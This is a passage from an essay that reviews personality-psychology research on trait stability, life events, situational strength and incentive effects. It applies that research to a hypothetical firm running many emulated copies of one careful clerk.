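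Firms can also stop a single lapse from causing harm. Many already require two signatures on a large payment. Suppose a second copy of Ruth checks every hour's work, and a mistake gets through only if both copies are at least four standard deviations below average at the time. If their states are independent, the chance of this in any given hour is about one in a billion. The firm would still have 250 troubled hours a day, but only about one uncaught mistake every four months. If a third copy also checked the work, the firm could expect thousands of years to pass between uncaught mistakes.

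But if the worker's and the checker's states correlate .5, about four mistakes a day get past both copies, instead of one every four months. If a mistake comes from a belief or blind spot that Ruth has always had, adding more of her copies as checkers helps very little. The firm would do better to have a different person's copies or ordinary software check the work, because these are less likely to go wrong at the same time for the same reason. It would also help to instruct the copies in small batches, so that a misunderstanding shows up in a hundred of them before it reaches the rest.

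## Long-running panels and major life events

Most diary studies last a few weeks, but a firm would want to run its copies for years. Psychologists get evidence over that length of time from panel studies, in which the same people answer the same questions every few years. Several of the largest panels began as surveys of income, work and health and added a short personality questionnaire later. The German Socio-Economic Panel, for instance, started in 1984 and has measured the Big Five since 2005.

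### How well people keep their rank

The best-known figures on rank-order stability come from Roberts and DelVecchio's *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (2000). They pooled 3,217 correlations between people's earlier and later scores from 152 studies and adjusted them all to an interval of 6.7 years.

| Age | Average correlation over 6.7 years |
|---|---|
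| Childhood | .31 |
| College years | .54 |
| 30 | .64 |
| 50 to 70 | .74 |

According to the rule in Funder's textbook, a 30-year-old who is more conscientious than most people has about an 82 percent chance of still being more conscientious than most nearly seven years later. For someone in their fifties, the chance is 87 percent.

In *Personality Stability and Change*, Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) updated earlier estimates using only studies published since 2005, with 189 samples and 178,503 people. Stability again rose through childhood and adolescence but barely increased after 25. Scanning a 55-year-old instead of a 30-year-old would therefore gain a firm less stability than those earlier estimates suggested. Researchers disagree about whether stability falls in old age, which led Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) to reanalyse two large panels in *The Development of the Rank-Order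 Stability of the Big Five*.

These correlations are all below 1, partly because questionnaires are imperfect. Someone who slept badly may answer differently without having changed. Raw correlations therefore make people look more changeable than they are, and extrapolations to longer periods depend heavily on how much researchers correct for this measurement error.

### Fifty and sixty years later

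In 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils aged about 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers traced the survivors six decades later. At about 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to do the same. None of the simple correlations between these ratings and the teachers' was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences in how raters scored people, Harris and colleagues estimated correlations of .26 for stable moods and .22 for conscientiousness, though the estimate for conscientiousness narrowly missed significance.

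This is weak evidence that people's traits change completely over a lifetime. The teachers rated each characteristic with a single question, and a teacher's opinion of a 14-year-old is a different measure from a pensioner's opinion of himself. The participants had also been more dependable than average as children, and a narrower range of scores usually lowers a correlation.

*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared self-ratings from 1,795 Americans in high school and again 50 years later, so the rater did not change. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was .23, or .31 after correction for measurement error. Depending on the trait, between 20 and 60 percent of people had changed by more than measurement error could plausibly explain. A correlation of .31 still predicts who will be above average about 65 percent of the time. That is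 impressive after 50 years, but it is a poor basis for deciding to copy someone a million times.

Both studies began in adolescence, when stability is low, but a firm would presumably scan an adult. The evidence on adults over such long periods is thin. Harris and colleagues cite a study of 99 men who took the same personality test in middle age and again 30 years later, with correlations from .28 to .74 across the test's 13 scales. They also cite a study that followed Harvard graduates from about age 22 to 67, in which the correlations were only .20 for neuroticism, .19 for extraversion and .38 for openness.

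### Extrapolating to two hundred years

A copy running at a thousand times human speed would live through 200 years in 73 days. Any prediction about its traits after that depends on an assumption about how stability declines with time. Two simple models of this decline fit much of the human evidence but lead to very different predictions.

In the decay model, the correlation between people's initial trait scores and their later ones shrinks by a constant proportion every year. James Conley estimated in 1984 that, after correction for measurement error, traits correlate about .98 from one year to the next. At that rate, the correlation after *t* years would be .98ᵗ, which approaches zero as *t* grows.

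In the stable-part model, some of the variance between people never changes, and only the rest fades. If *c* is the share that never changes and *s* is the yearly stability of the rest, the correlation after *t* years is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*ᵗ

This levels off at *c*, for which published values vary. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, attribute 83 percent of the reliable variance in personality traits to stable influences. In a 2019 article, Schimmack reports the result of the same work as about 70 percent, with a yearly stability of only .3 for the rest. His estimate for conscientiousness, from four waves of the German panel, is 64 percent.

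The table uses the 70 percent figure and shows what each model would mean for copies of Ruth, the accounts clerk, if she starts two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. It assumes that traits follow a bell curve and that each copy drifts as a human with her score would.

| Years lived | Correlation, decay model | Copies below average | Correlation, stable-part model | Copies below average |
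|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .82 | 0.2% | .70 | 2.5% |
| 20 | .67 | 4% | .70 | 2.5% |
| 50 | .36 | 22% | .70 | 2.5% |
| 200 | .02 | 49% | .70 | 2.5% |

In the decay model, Ruth's copies are hardly more careful after 200 years than copies of a person picked at random. In the stable-part model, they are still 1.4 standard deviations above the average for other minds that have lived just as long, although 25,000 copies in a million have fallen below that average.

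The two curves cross at about 18 years, so a single correlation over 20 years, about the limit of most good panels, can hardly distinguish them. After 40 years, the decay model predicts .45 and the stable-part model predicts .70, a difference that should be easy to see. Damian and colleagues' corrected figure of .31 after 50 years is much closer to the decay model. But a defender of the stable-part model could reply that the part that never changes is smaller in teenagers than in adults, and nobody has comparable data on people first measured at 30 or 40.

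Repeated measurements help even over shorter periods. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) applies a method devised by David Heise to an American panel that measured people three times, about ten years apart. Suppose that every observed correlation is the true stability multiplied by the reliability of the questionnaire. Multiplying the two ten-year correlations then counts the reliability twice, while the twenty-year correlation counts it only once, so

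reliability = (first ten-year correlation × second ten-year correlation) / twenty-year correlation

For conscientiousness, this is .78 × .83 / .77, or .84. Dividing the twenty-year correlation of .77 by .84 gives a true stability of about .92 over 20 years, or .9956 a year. That is only slightly higher than Conley's .98, but it raises the decay model's predicted correlation after 200 years from .02 to .41. The forecast for a very old copy therefore depends almost entirely on small differences in yearly stability that no human panel can measure well.

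The same panel also gives some evidence against a simple stable-part model. If the changing part faded within a few years, the twenty-year correlations should be as high as the ten-year ones, but they were slightly lower for all five traits. Replication Index notes, though, that three measurements are too few to test the models properly. For example, the questionnaire might become more reliable as people age, or some of the variance might be permanent while the rest fades slowly.

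With four measurements, Schimmack could separate a permanent part from a changing one. The changing part had a yearly stability of about .7, higher than in his earlier work with Anusic. But his data covered only 12 years, so "permanent" can only mean that the part didn't visibly change in that time. A part with a yearly stability of .995 would correlate .94 with itself after 12 years, which is easy to mistake for permanence, but only .37 after 200 years.

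To tell the models apart, researchers would need to measure people with the same questionnaire at least four or five times over 40 years or more, starting in adulthood. The German panel could provide this data in 2045. Even then, forecasting the traits of a 200-year-old copy would mean extrapolating a curve beyond the last data point, because no human panel will ever reach 200 years.

Human curves also might not apply to copies at all. The inflexibility that Hanson expects in old minds might keep copies' rank order more stable than the decay model predicts, although Bleidorn and colleagues found that stability increases little after age 25, which doesn't support this. Damian and colleagues mention two likely causes of lasting stability in humans: genes and people's tendency to seek similar roles and surroundings throughout life. A copy would keep whatever Ruth's genes had done to her brain,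 but it might not be able to choose its surroundings, which could make its traits less stable.

### Rising and falling averages

Correlations don't show changes that everybody shares, so researchers study average levels separately. The largest recent analysis, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), combined data on 166,971 people from eight panels in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, and estimated the average level of each trait at every age.

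Average conscientiousness was .48 standard deviations higher at 90 than at 15. Yet when Wright and colleagues added up all the changes from one age to the next, treating rises and falls alike, the total was 1.91. The rises must have totalled about 1.20 and the falls about .71, so most of the movement cancelled out.

The 1.91 probably overstates the real movement, because it counts every change as positive, so errors in the estimates can't cancel out. If nothing had really changed, but the estimate for each age were off by about a hundredth of a standard deviation, independently of the others, the total over 75 years would still be about .85. The figure also describes the group's average, so it can't show how far any one person moved. Some people must have moved much further than the average, and others hardly at all.

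Agreeableness had a net rise of .22, but its yearly changes added up to 1.48 when rises and falls were both counted as positive. The Big Five traits changed about as much over the lifespan as self-esteem and life satisfaction did. Yet when Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between ages 15 and 90, the respondents rated the Big Five among the most stable. An employer who shared this belief would probably check on copied minds too seldom.

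Even the direction of change is uncertain. Damian and colleagues found that people matured by about half a standard deviation per trait over 50 years. But Schimmack found no steady rise in conscientiousness in the German panel, where the trait was .26 standard deviations lower in 2017 than in 2005. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues followed 1,110 adults of Mexican origin for 12 years and found that all five traits fell slightly (*Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, 2021).

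Hanson's expectation that copies will grow more conscientious and agreeable with age therefore has only modest support within a human lifetime, and extrapolating much further gives absurd results. Wright and colleagues found a net increase in conscientiousness of about .0065 standard deviations a year. At that rate, a copy with a thousand years' experience would be more than six standard deviations above where it started, and more careful than any human who has ever lived. The increase would have to stop somewhere, but we can't tell from human data where.

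### What a new job or a divorce does to traits

Panels can also show whether people's traits change when their circumstances do, but simply comparing people before and after an event is misleading. Many people start their first job at an age when they are becoming more conscientious anyway, so a researcher who followed only new employees might credit the job with a change that comes with age. People who go through an event may also have been different beforehand. In a 2016 study of parenthood, Manon van Scheppingen and colleagues compared parents with people who had no children. Once they allowed for differences that existed before the birth, becoming a parent was not followed by changes in the Big Five.

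*Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) pooled 44 studies with 121,187 participants. It found small but reliable changes after some events, with larger and more consistent effects for work than for love. Most of the studies had no comparison group, but the effects were about the same in those that did, so the problem van Scheppingen raised doesn't seem to account for them.

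In *Life events and personality trait change*, Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025) analyzed the raw data from 196,256 people in seven panels. They used the same method in each panel to study ten events, including marriage, childbirth, divorce, the death of a partner, a new job, unemployment and retirement. They compared each person with themselves at other times, which removes lasting differences between people, and estimated the normal effect of age from people who had not gone through the event.

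A new job raised conscientiousness by .05 standard deviations after one year and .04 after two. An increase of .05 would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The statistically significant effects on the Big Five averaged .05, so the average over all effects was probably smaller. Life events explained about .04 percent of the variation in people's traits over time. Retirement had no detectable effect on any trait, and unemployment had none on conscientiousness.

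The results for widowhood are the most encouraging for a firm that wants lasting diligence. A year after losing a partner, people's life satisfaction was almost half a standard deviation lower. Their conscientiousness fell by .06 in one analysis and did not change detectably in another. Most people apparently stay about as orderly and dependable as they were, even after such a serious disruption.

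Even the finding about new jobs does not show that jobs make people careful. Some people may have found work because they were already becoming more orderly, and comparing people with themselves can't rule this out. If the job is the cause, at least two theories could describe what happens next. Haehner and colleagues describe one in which behaviour that a job demands every day gradually becomes habit and then part of the person's character. In another, traits fluctuate around a largely genetic set point that only strong influences move permanently. If the habit theory is right, a copy might stay careful only while its job demanded care, whereas a set point might keep a careful copy careful for much longer in a careless workplace.

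### Why people react differently

A small average effect can hide large individual effects. If an event makes half of people 0.5 standard deviations more conscientious and the other half 0.5 standard deviations less conscientious, the average change is zero even though everyone has changed. A firm that copies one person needs to know which group that person would be in.

In *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, Oeltjen and Kandler (2026) examined why life events affect people's traits differently. They assessed 623 people in Germany three times at two-year intervals and also collected reports from up to three people who knew each participant. The effects of 21 kinds of event depended on age and gender, on how long ago the event had happened, on whether it had happened before, and on whether the person saw it as good or bad and as controllable.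 People who saw a work event more positively tended to increase more in conscientiousness. A copied mind that saw its new environment as good might therefore change differently from one that saw it as bad.

Conscientiousness fell after the birth of a child or the start of a relationship, but almost exclusively in ratings by other people. Nearly all earlier studies had relied on self-ratings, so they could not have detected this. A firm that only asked its copies how careful they were might miss a decline that their colleagues could see.

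Some of this variety is probably chance. Oeltjen and Kandler tested 21 events and six traits. For each combination, they tested five effects on the average and five on the spread, separately for each kind of rater. That makes about 2,500 tests, of which around 125 would look significant even if events had no effect. The few results on which both kinds of rater agreed are more believable. One is that people became less agreeable after a mental illness or addiction.

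Oeltjen and Kandler also compared four large reviews of life events, including one by Bühler and colleagues and one by Haehner and colleagues. No effect appeared in all four reviews, and only five appeared in at least three, including a rise in conscientiousness when people enter working life. Oeltjen and Kandler doubt that adding more conditions will ever produce a model that is both accurate and simple enough to use, since each person's reaction may depend on hundreds of circumstances.

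### Sharper breaks with ordinary life

Marriage and retirement are common enough that most people know what to expect and have friends who have been through them. Some experiences differ more sharply from a person's earlier life, and the few studies of them have produced less consistent results.

Military service is probably the closest ordinary equivalent to a life under orders. In 2012, Joshua Jackson and colleagues reported that young German men who went through military training were less agreeable afterward than a comparison group. The difference remained five years later, when many had gone on to university or civilian jobs. The comparison group matters because less agreeable men had also been more likely to join. If agreeableness is any guide to docility, years of taking orders may not make a person more docile by nature, even if they obey at the time.

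*Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* reports that over six years, students' agreeableness rose by .72 standard deviations, about fourteen times the typical effect of a single event in Haehner and colleagues' data. Their conscientiousness fell by .25, even though medical schools presumably admit diligent people and demand hard work. Scores in the first and sixth years correlated at .58 for conscientiousness and .50 for agreeableness, so the students' rank order also changed considerably.

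Some of the rise in agreeableness may have come from growing older, and the fall in conscientiousness may be partly an illusion. A student who was the hardest worker at school may feel average among other medical students and give a lower self-rating on the questionnaire. If Ruth's copies compared themselves only with one another, each might likewise rate itself as average in carefulness, even if the whole group had become more or less careful.

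Migration changes a person's language, work and neighbours all at once. Among the adults in Atherton and colleagues' study, changes in the Big Five had little to do with age at immigration, and trait scores correlated between .66 and .80 over the 12 years. But the migrants had already moved when the study began, so the results describe their stability in the new country, not the effect of the move.

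Findings on unemployment conflict. Bühler and colleagues cite one study in which people became less conscientious and less calm, another in which agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness changed differently over time for men and women, and others that found no change. Haehner and colleagues counted anyone who became unemployed, for however long, so people who found work again within weeks could have masked larger changes in those out of work for years.

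### Why small effects of common events set no upper limit

Even if widowhood barely changes people's conscientiousness, waking up as software could change it much more, because the average effect of common events does not limit the effect of an event that nobody has experienced.

One reason is that the share of variation an event explains depends on how common the event is. In a country where everybody has enough to eat, diet explains little of the variation in people's heights, but a famine would still stunt children's growth. If a fraction *p* of people go through an event that changes a trait by *b* standard deviations, the event accounts for roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*b*² of the variance. An event that happens to one person in 10,000 and lowers conscientiousness by a full standard deviation would explain only 0.01 percent. About 20 people across Haehner and colleagues' seven panels would have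 gone through it, and the researchers studied an event in a panel only if more than 150 people in that panel had experienced it.

Common events also leave most of a person's life unchanged. A widow usually has the same body, language and friends as before, and often the same home and job. Some of the apparent stability of her personality may come from these things. A copy could lose all of them on the same day, and no panel can show whether the effects of losing them separately would add up. If they did, ten changes of .05 standard deviations would total half a standard deviation. But a person who can cope with losing either a job or a partner may not cope with losing both.

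Researchers also don't know how effects grow with the size of a disruption. Suppose that copying is, in some sense, ten times as disruptive as starting a new job. The effect would be half a standard deviation if it grew in proportion to the disruption, but five standard deviations if it grew with the square. For the events that ordinary people experience, the two rules might differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to detect when reactions vary so much.

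Brain damage can change personality a great deal, and Harris and colleagues left three people with dementia out of their analysis for that reason. Dementia destroys brain tissue, and a good emulation should not do anything comparable. But a small copying error, such as the hormonal one mentioned earlier, might resemble a brain disease more than a divorce, and panels of healthy people would then be a poor guide to its likely effect.

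The effect could also be small. A copy of Ruth in a familiar virtual office, with the same work and a manager she knew, might find the change less upsetting than a divorce. The panels give some reason to hope that this copy would keep its traits, at least for its first few subjective decades, but much less reason to hope the same of a copy put in charge of thousands of others and left running for two centuries.

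## Workplace studies of when traits show in behaviour

A trait can stay the same for decades and still show far more in one job than in another. Panel studies mostly record people's answers to questionnaires, so a firm can't use them to work out how much of Ruth's good work comes from her conscientiousness and how much from the way her office is run. Organisational psychologists have studied this because employers who give applicants personality tests want to know which jobs the results are useful for.

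### Strong and weak situations

In the 1970s Mischel suggested that situations differ in strength, meaning how strongly they signal or enforce one way of behaving. *Dissecting Situational Strength* (Dalal, Meyer and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Army, lists his conditions for a strong situation: everyone interprets it the same way, knows what to do, and has the skills and enough reason to do it. The usual example is a red traffic light, where both bold and cautious drivers stop. At a yellow light, bold drivers tend to speed up and cautious ones tend to brake, so a driver's response reveals something about them.

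For decades, researchers measured situational strength in whatever way suited their study. *A Review and Synthesis of Situational Strength in the Organizational Sciences* (Meyer, Dalal and Hermida, 2010) sorted these measures into four parts.

- Clarity is how easily workers can find out and understand what the job requires. A clerk with step-by-step instructions for closing the month's accounts has less to decide than one whose manager only says "sort out the books".
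- Consistency is how well the requirements fit together. If one manager wants to pay invoices at once and another wants to wait until the end of the month, the clerk has to choose, and personality can affect the choice.
- Constraints are outside limits on a worker's freedom to decide and act. Payment software that rejects every invoice without an order number makes careful and careless clerks do the same thing.
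- Consequences are how much a worker's actions matter to anyone. Dalal and colleagues contrast tour guides, whose slips are mostly harmless, with explosives handlers, who have good reason to be careful whatever their personality.

A job can be strong in one of these ways and weak in another. When Dalal and colleagues surveyed 588 full-time workers, clarity correlated .74 with consistency but only .05 with constraints. So the firm can infer almost nothing about how much freedom Ruth has from the fact that her office gives clear instructions.

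### A small model of strength

The idea fits in one line:

behaviour = (1 − *s*) × trait + *s* × rule

Here *s* is the strength of the situation. When *s* is 0, people act entirely on their traits, and when it is 1, they all do exactly what the rule requires. Suppose two clerks, Nora and Sam, score 6 and 4 for trait carefulness on the usual 1-to-7 scale, and the office rule requires a carefulness of 6.

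| Strength of the situation | Nora's carefulness | Sam's carefulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| .5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| .8 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

In an office with a strength of .8, a manager who rates carefulness to the nearest whole number gives both clerks, Sam and Nora, a 6. If they move to a job with a strength of .1, Sam's carefulness drops to 4.2 and Nora's stays the same. The new job would seem to have made Sam careless, although his trait has not changed.

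In the model, a stronger situation makes people behave more alike, but that alone doesn't make traits worse predictors of behaviour. If nothing else affected behaviour, it would correlate perfectly with the trait at every situation strength below 1, because the gaps between people would all shrink in proportion. The correlation drops only if something else, such as luck or a bad night's sleep, adds variation that the situation doesn't shrink. If that variation is as large as the variation in the trait, the correlation is .67 at a strength of .1 and .20 at a strength of .8. If the situation shrinks the effects of these other factors as much as it shrinks the effects of the trait, the correlation is about .71 at both strengths. So evidence that a strong situation makes people more alike doesn't by itself show that their personalities have become less informative.

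### Which trait a situation brings out

A situation's strength determines how much traits in general can affect behaviour. In 2003 Robert Tett and Dawn Burnett published trait activation theory to explain which trait will show in a given situation.

A cue is anything in a situation that gives a trait an occasion to show. It can come from the task, such as a column of figures that doesn't add up; from other people, such as an angry customer; or from the organisation, such as a firm's practice of praising staff who report mistakes. People then respond according to how much of the trait they have. Ruth tracks down the error in the figures, while a careless clerk moves on. If the figures always added up, this difference between them wouldn't show.

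Whether behaviour that expresses a trait counts as good performance depends on what the employer values. A sociable salesperson probably sells more by chatting with customers but gets less done when chatting with colleagues. Tett and Burnett call the customers a demand and the colleagues a distracter. The salesperson expresses the same trait with both, so a drop in performance doesn't show that a trait has faded. A copy of Ruth that double-checked everything would do poorly in a job that needed quick guesses, despite being as careful as ever.

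A situation's strength doesn't determine whether it activates a particular trait. A fire drill is a strong situation, and it reveals little about anybody because everyone walks out. An evening alone is weak, but it won't show whether a person is kind, because there is nobody to be kind to. An unattended cash box leaves people free to act and also gives them a chance to be honest or dishonest, so an employer would learn more from it than from either of the others. Tett and Hal Guterman had tested part of this in 2000. They gave people a personality test on five traits, including empathy and organisation, and asked what they would do in various scenarios. Traits generally predicted intentions best when the scenario matched the trait, though people may not do what they say they would.

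### Personality and performance in different jobs

In a 1993 study of managers, Barrick and Mount found that personality mattered more in jobs with more autonomy. According to Dalal and colleagues, that study and later work found almost no link between conscientiousness and performance in jobs with little autonomy, and a clear positive link in jobs with much autonomy.

Meyer, Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio compared whole occupations in a 2009 meta-analysis. *Understanding the Relationship between Situational Strength and Burnout* summarises their finding that conscientiousness predicted performance better in occupations with few constraints and mild consequences. Dalal and colleagues report that the correlation was .09 in extremely strong occupations, such as nuclear equipment technicians and streetcar operators, and .24 in extremely weak ones, such as curators and poets. By the rule in Funder's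 textbook, a conscientiousness test would pick out the better-than-average performers about 55 percent of the time in the strong occupations and 62 percent in the weak ones. In the small model, that gap would mean the trait counts about 2.7 times as much in the weak occupations, assuming that other influences vary equally in both groups.

Judge and Zapata's *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited* (2015) is the most thorough test of both theories. They collected 125 studies of personality and job performance, each covering a single occupation, and looked up the occupations in O*NET, an American database that rates jobs from 0 to 100 on many features. They used those ratings to predict how strongly each trait correlated with performance. In the table, a positive number means the trait predicted performance better in jobs with more of that feature, other features being equal.

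| Trait | Freedom in how to do the work | Serious outcomes of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .30 | .02 |
| Emotional stability | .29 | .00 |
| Extraversion | .35 | .02 |
| Agreeableness | .42 | −.32 |
| Openness | .20 | −.23 |

All five traits were better predictors when workers had more freedom. When the work had serious consequences, such as responsibility for other people's safety, only agreeableness and openness became weaker predictors. The 2009 result for conscientiousness was therefore probably due more to constraints than to consequences, so high stakes alone may not make careless people careful.

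The results also supported trait activation. Conscientiousness predicted performance better in jobs where people work independently, openness in jobs that need new ideas, and extraversion in jobs that involve competition or angry customers. Altogether, 24 of the 40 effects that Judge and Zapata tested were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. Trait activation explained more than situation strength did for every trait in one comparison and for four of the five in another.

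Agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to docility, predicted performance much better in jobs that needed attention to detail (.41) and much worse in jobs that involved competition (−.40). Judge and Zapata hadn't expected the result about detail, but they suggest that agreeable people comply with rules and procedures, which matters in work such as accounting. If so, Ruth's agreeableness suits her present job but could become a handicap in the fiercely competitive economy that Hanson forecasts.

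Judge and Zapata also found, contrary to their prediction, that conscientiousness predicted performance less well in jobs that need attention to detail (−.19). When they separated its components, dutifulness and order helped more in such jobs and striving for achievement helped less. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, so it needs a fresh test. It suggests that an employer who wants careful clerks should look at the components of the score, since a tidy person and an ambitious person can have the same total.

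Even under favourable conditions, these correlations are modest. Judge and Zapata estimate that agreeableness correlates .31 with performance in the weakest situations, against an average of .11, or .06 by a separate calculation in the same paper. Someone using a correlation of .31 to predict whether a worker will perform above or below average would still be wrong about a third of the time.

Hiring may also explain some of the difference between jobs. Nuclear plants presumably turn away careless applicants, so their technicians may be more alike in conscientiousness than poets are, which would lower the correlation. This could account for part of the gap even if the situation had no effect. The best test would follow the same people from a tightly run job into one with more freedom. Each of the 125 studies covered only one occupation, so none could follow people from one occupation to another.

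### How good the evidence for strength is

In *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, Cooper and Withey (2009) traced the claim that strong situations dampen personality to its origins and found little direct evidence for it. Many psychologists had treated the claim as settled long before anyone tested it properly.

Part of the problem was that researchers could count almost anything as situational strength. Dalal and colleagues describe one study that treated office politics as a sign of a weak situation, because politics blurs what counts as good behaviour, and another that treated feedback on a task as a sign of a strong one. Both studies supported the hypothesis that personality matters more in weak situations, but with definitions this loose, a researcher can usually decide which situation was weak after seeing where personality mattered more.

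For *Revisiting situational strength* (2024), Li, Balliet and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which removes much of that freedom. They combined 301 results from 25,670 people in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but the group does best if everybody cooperates. People's behaviour varied less in strong situations than in weak ones. The researchers also had ratings of how strong the situation seemed in 138 experimental conditions, and behaviour varied less where those ratings were higher.

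This is good evidence that strong situations make people behave more alike, at least in games about cooperation, but as the small model shows, it isn't yet evidence that traits predict behaviour less well in those situations.

Behaviour can also become uniform without any rule. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* compares situations to exam questions. A question can't separate good students from bad ones if everyone gets it right or everyone gets it wrong. Hardly anyone is aggressive without provocation and many people are when the provocation is extreme, so differences in aggressiveness show mostly between these extremes. Milgram's experiments fit this pattern. When participants chose the shock levels themselves, only one in 40 went to the maximum, so that version showed very little about how the other 39 differed. Milgram's first version, in which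 26 of 40 obeyed, separated people far better.

An employer who picks a template for its traits should worry about extreme conditions. If life as a copy were bad enough to make almost anybody rebel, copies of a docile template would rebel too, and careful selection would have helped the employer very little.

### When rules make people less alike

Dalal and colleagues expected personality to matter less in strong jobs for both helpful behaviour and misconduct. Their 588 workers reported how often they did helpful things, such as assisting a supervisor without being asked, and harmful things, such as disclosing confidential information.

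The prediction held for helping. Conscientious people helped noticeably more than others in jobs with unclear requirements, but the trait made almost no difference in jobs with very clear ones. The result for misconduct was the reverse of the prediction. Their figures imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in conscientiousness went with about 0.2 standard deviations less misconduct in jobs with few constraints, but about 0.7 less in jobs with many. Agreeableness showed the same pattern.

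Dalal and colleagues suggest one explanation, reactance, which is the urge to push back when somebody restricts one's freedom. Conscientious and agreeable people might put up with tight rules while others retaliate. This can't be confirmed from the survey, because employers may also impose more rules on people who misbehave. People who reported more helping also reported slightly more misconduct, which is a little odd. Some may have ticked high numbers throughout, which could create part of the pattern.

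Research on actual dishonesty makes the finding easier to believe. Li's 2025 dissertation, *Unlocking Personality*, reports experiments in which people could gain by being dishonest. A strong situation did not always make people behave more alike, and it could widen the differences between them when it also offered a good opportunity to express the relevant traits.

*Psychologists found a surprisingly simple way to keep narcissists from cheating* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that seems to point the other way. Among full-time employees, narcissistic people behaved more unethically than others, but the link disappeared when opportunities for personal gain were limited and the situation called for deliberation. The results may be compatible, because dishonest people can still break a rule against cheating but can't cheat without an opportunity.

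The small model leaves this out because it uses the same *s* for everyone. Suppose instead that people differ in how much weight they give to rules. Two clerks both have trait carefulness of 3, and the rule requires 6. One gives the rule a weight of .9 and behaves at 5.7, while the other gives it .4 and behaves at 4.2. If the rule had required only 3, both would have behaved at 3. On this view, docility is more like the weight a person gives to other people's rules than like a trait score, and it shows only when the rules require something the person wouldn't have done anyway.

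An employer looking for both diligence and docility would therefore need to watch people in two different settings. Diligence shows best when nobody says how to do the work, and docility when somebody gives an unwelcome order that the person could refuse. Ruth may have been careful for fifteen years without receiving an order she seriously disliked. The employer would also want to know whether some people's traits withstand the influence of situations better than others'. *Personality strength and situational influences on behavior* calls this personality strength and notes that researchers have rarely studied it in organisations.

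### Judging Ruth from a tightly run office

Suppose Ruth's office has a strength of .8 and a rule that asks for 6, and her manager rates her carefulness at 5.8. Turning the model around gives her trait:

trait = (behaviour − *s* × rule) / (1 − *s*)

The estimate of her trait is (5.8 − 4.8) / .2, or 5. Dividing by .2 multiplies any error in the rating by five. If her true carefulness in the office could be anywhere from 5.6 to 6.0, her trait could be anywhere from 4 to 6, so she could be like either Sam or Nora. In a job with a strength of .1, the same error in the rating would change the estimate of her trait by only about a quarter of a point.

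If the errors in the ratings are random, the firm would need about 20 ratings from the tight office to learn as much about Ruth as from one rating in the free job. If her manager always overrates her by 0.2, more ratings won't help. The firm would also have to know the strength, *s*, which nobody has measured in these terms for any real office. If *s* were actually .9, the same rating of 5.8 would imply a trait of 4.

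Ruth could have left during her fifteen years at the office, so her staying may also be a sign that it suits her. Dalal and colleagues found that people who felt their job was too strong or too weak a situation for them were less satisfied and more inclined to quit. Someone who likes clear instructions may do excellent work with them and struggle without them. Li and Wilt point out that people also shape their situations, and Ruth may have persuaded her manager to adopt some of the procedures that keep her careful.

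Good conduct in a tightly run job is therefore weak evidence of good character. A firm that plans to give its copies much freedom should look at the parts of Ruth's record where she had the most freedom. A project she ran alone would be better evidence than many months of routine invoices.

A firm that can keep its copies in an equally strict virtual office could choose almost any competent clerk, because at a strength of .8, copies of Sam would be only 0.4 points less careful than copies of Nora. But the firm would then rely on the office to keep the copies careful. If the office's strength fell to .1, the carefulness of every copy of Sam would drop from 5.6 to 4.2 at once.

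## What happens when incentives, monitoring or power change

Studies of strict and free jobs compare different people, but some researchers have followed the same people through a change in what they could gain, lose or get away with. The participants' behaviour often changed much faster than trait scores do in panel studies, and it changed far more in some people than in others.

### Sick leave before and after probation

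In the 1990s, a large Italian bank could dismiss new employees at will for their first three months. After that, the bank had to be able to justify a dismissal in court, and if it lost, it had to take the worker back and pay the missed wages. Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and Employment Protection*, used this change to test whether people work differently once they can hardly lose their jobs.

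A study followed 545 male and 313 female employees for 52 weeks each, 12 on probation and 40 after it. They were off sick for 0.68 percent of their working time during probation and 1.50 percent afterwards. Over a working year of 240 days, those rates equal about 1.6 and 3.6 sick days.

The rise in absence after probation hardly changed when Ichino and Riphahn allowed for the month of hiring. The season could have mattered because, if the bank hired mostly in November, its new employees would finish probation in February, when many people are ill anyway. The rise also remained after adjustments for employees' age, sex and education, the features of each branch, and any steady increase in absence as people settled in. *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (2005) addresses two more explanations. New employees might try hardest while managers are still forming an opinion of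 them, or they might slowly learn how much absence their colleagues tolerate. Either process would raise absence gradually, but absence jumped when the protection began, most clearly among men.

This is strong evidence that job security caused the rise in absence, although everybody left probation after three months, so the effect of any other change at that point would be indistinguishable. It is weaker evidence of laziness, because some employees may have come to work ill during probation and then felt free to stay at home. Ichino and Riphahn also point out that people can probably avoid absence more easily for three months than for years, so a permanent threat of dismissal might reduce absence less than a short one.

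Their prediction came from a simple model. A worker enjoys days off, but each one adds to the risk of dismissal, so the worker keeps taking them until

value of one more day off = (1 − *p*) × added risk of dismissal × cost of losing the job

Here *p* is the degree of legal protection, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and the added risk is what the worker would face without any protection. When *p* is 1, the right-hand side is zero, and the worker in the model has no reason to go to work. Yet the protected bank employees missed only 1.5 percent of their working time. Their protection wasn't quite complete, and most had careers at the bank ahead of them, but habit, interest in the job or conscience may also have kept them at work.

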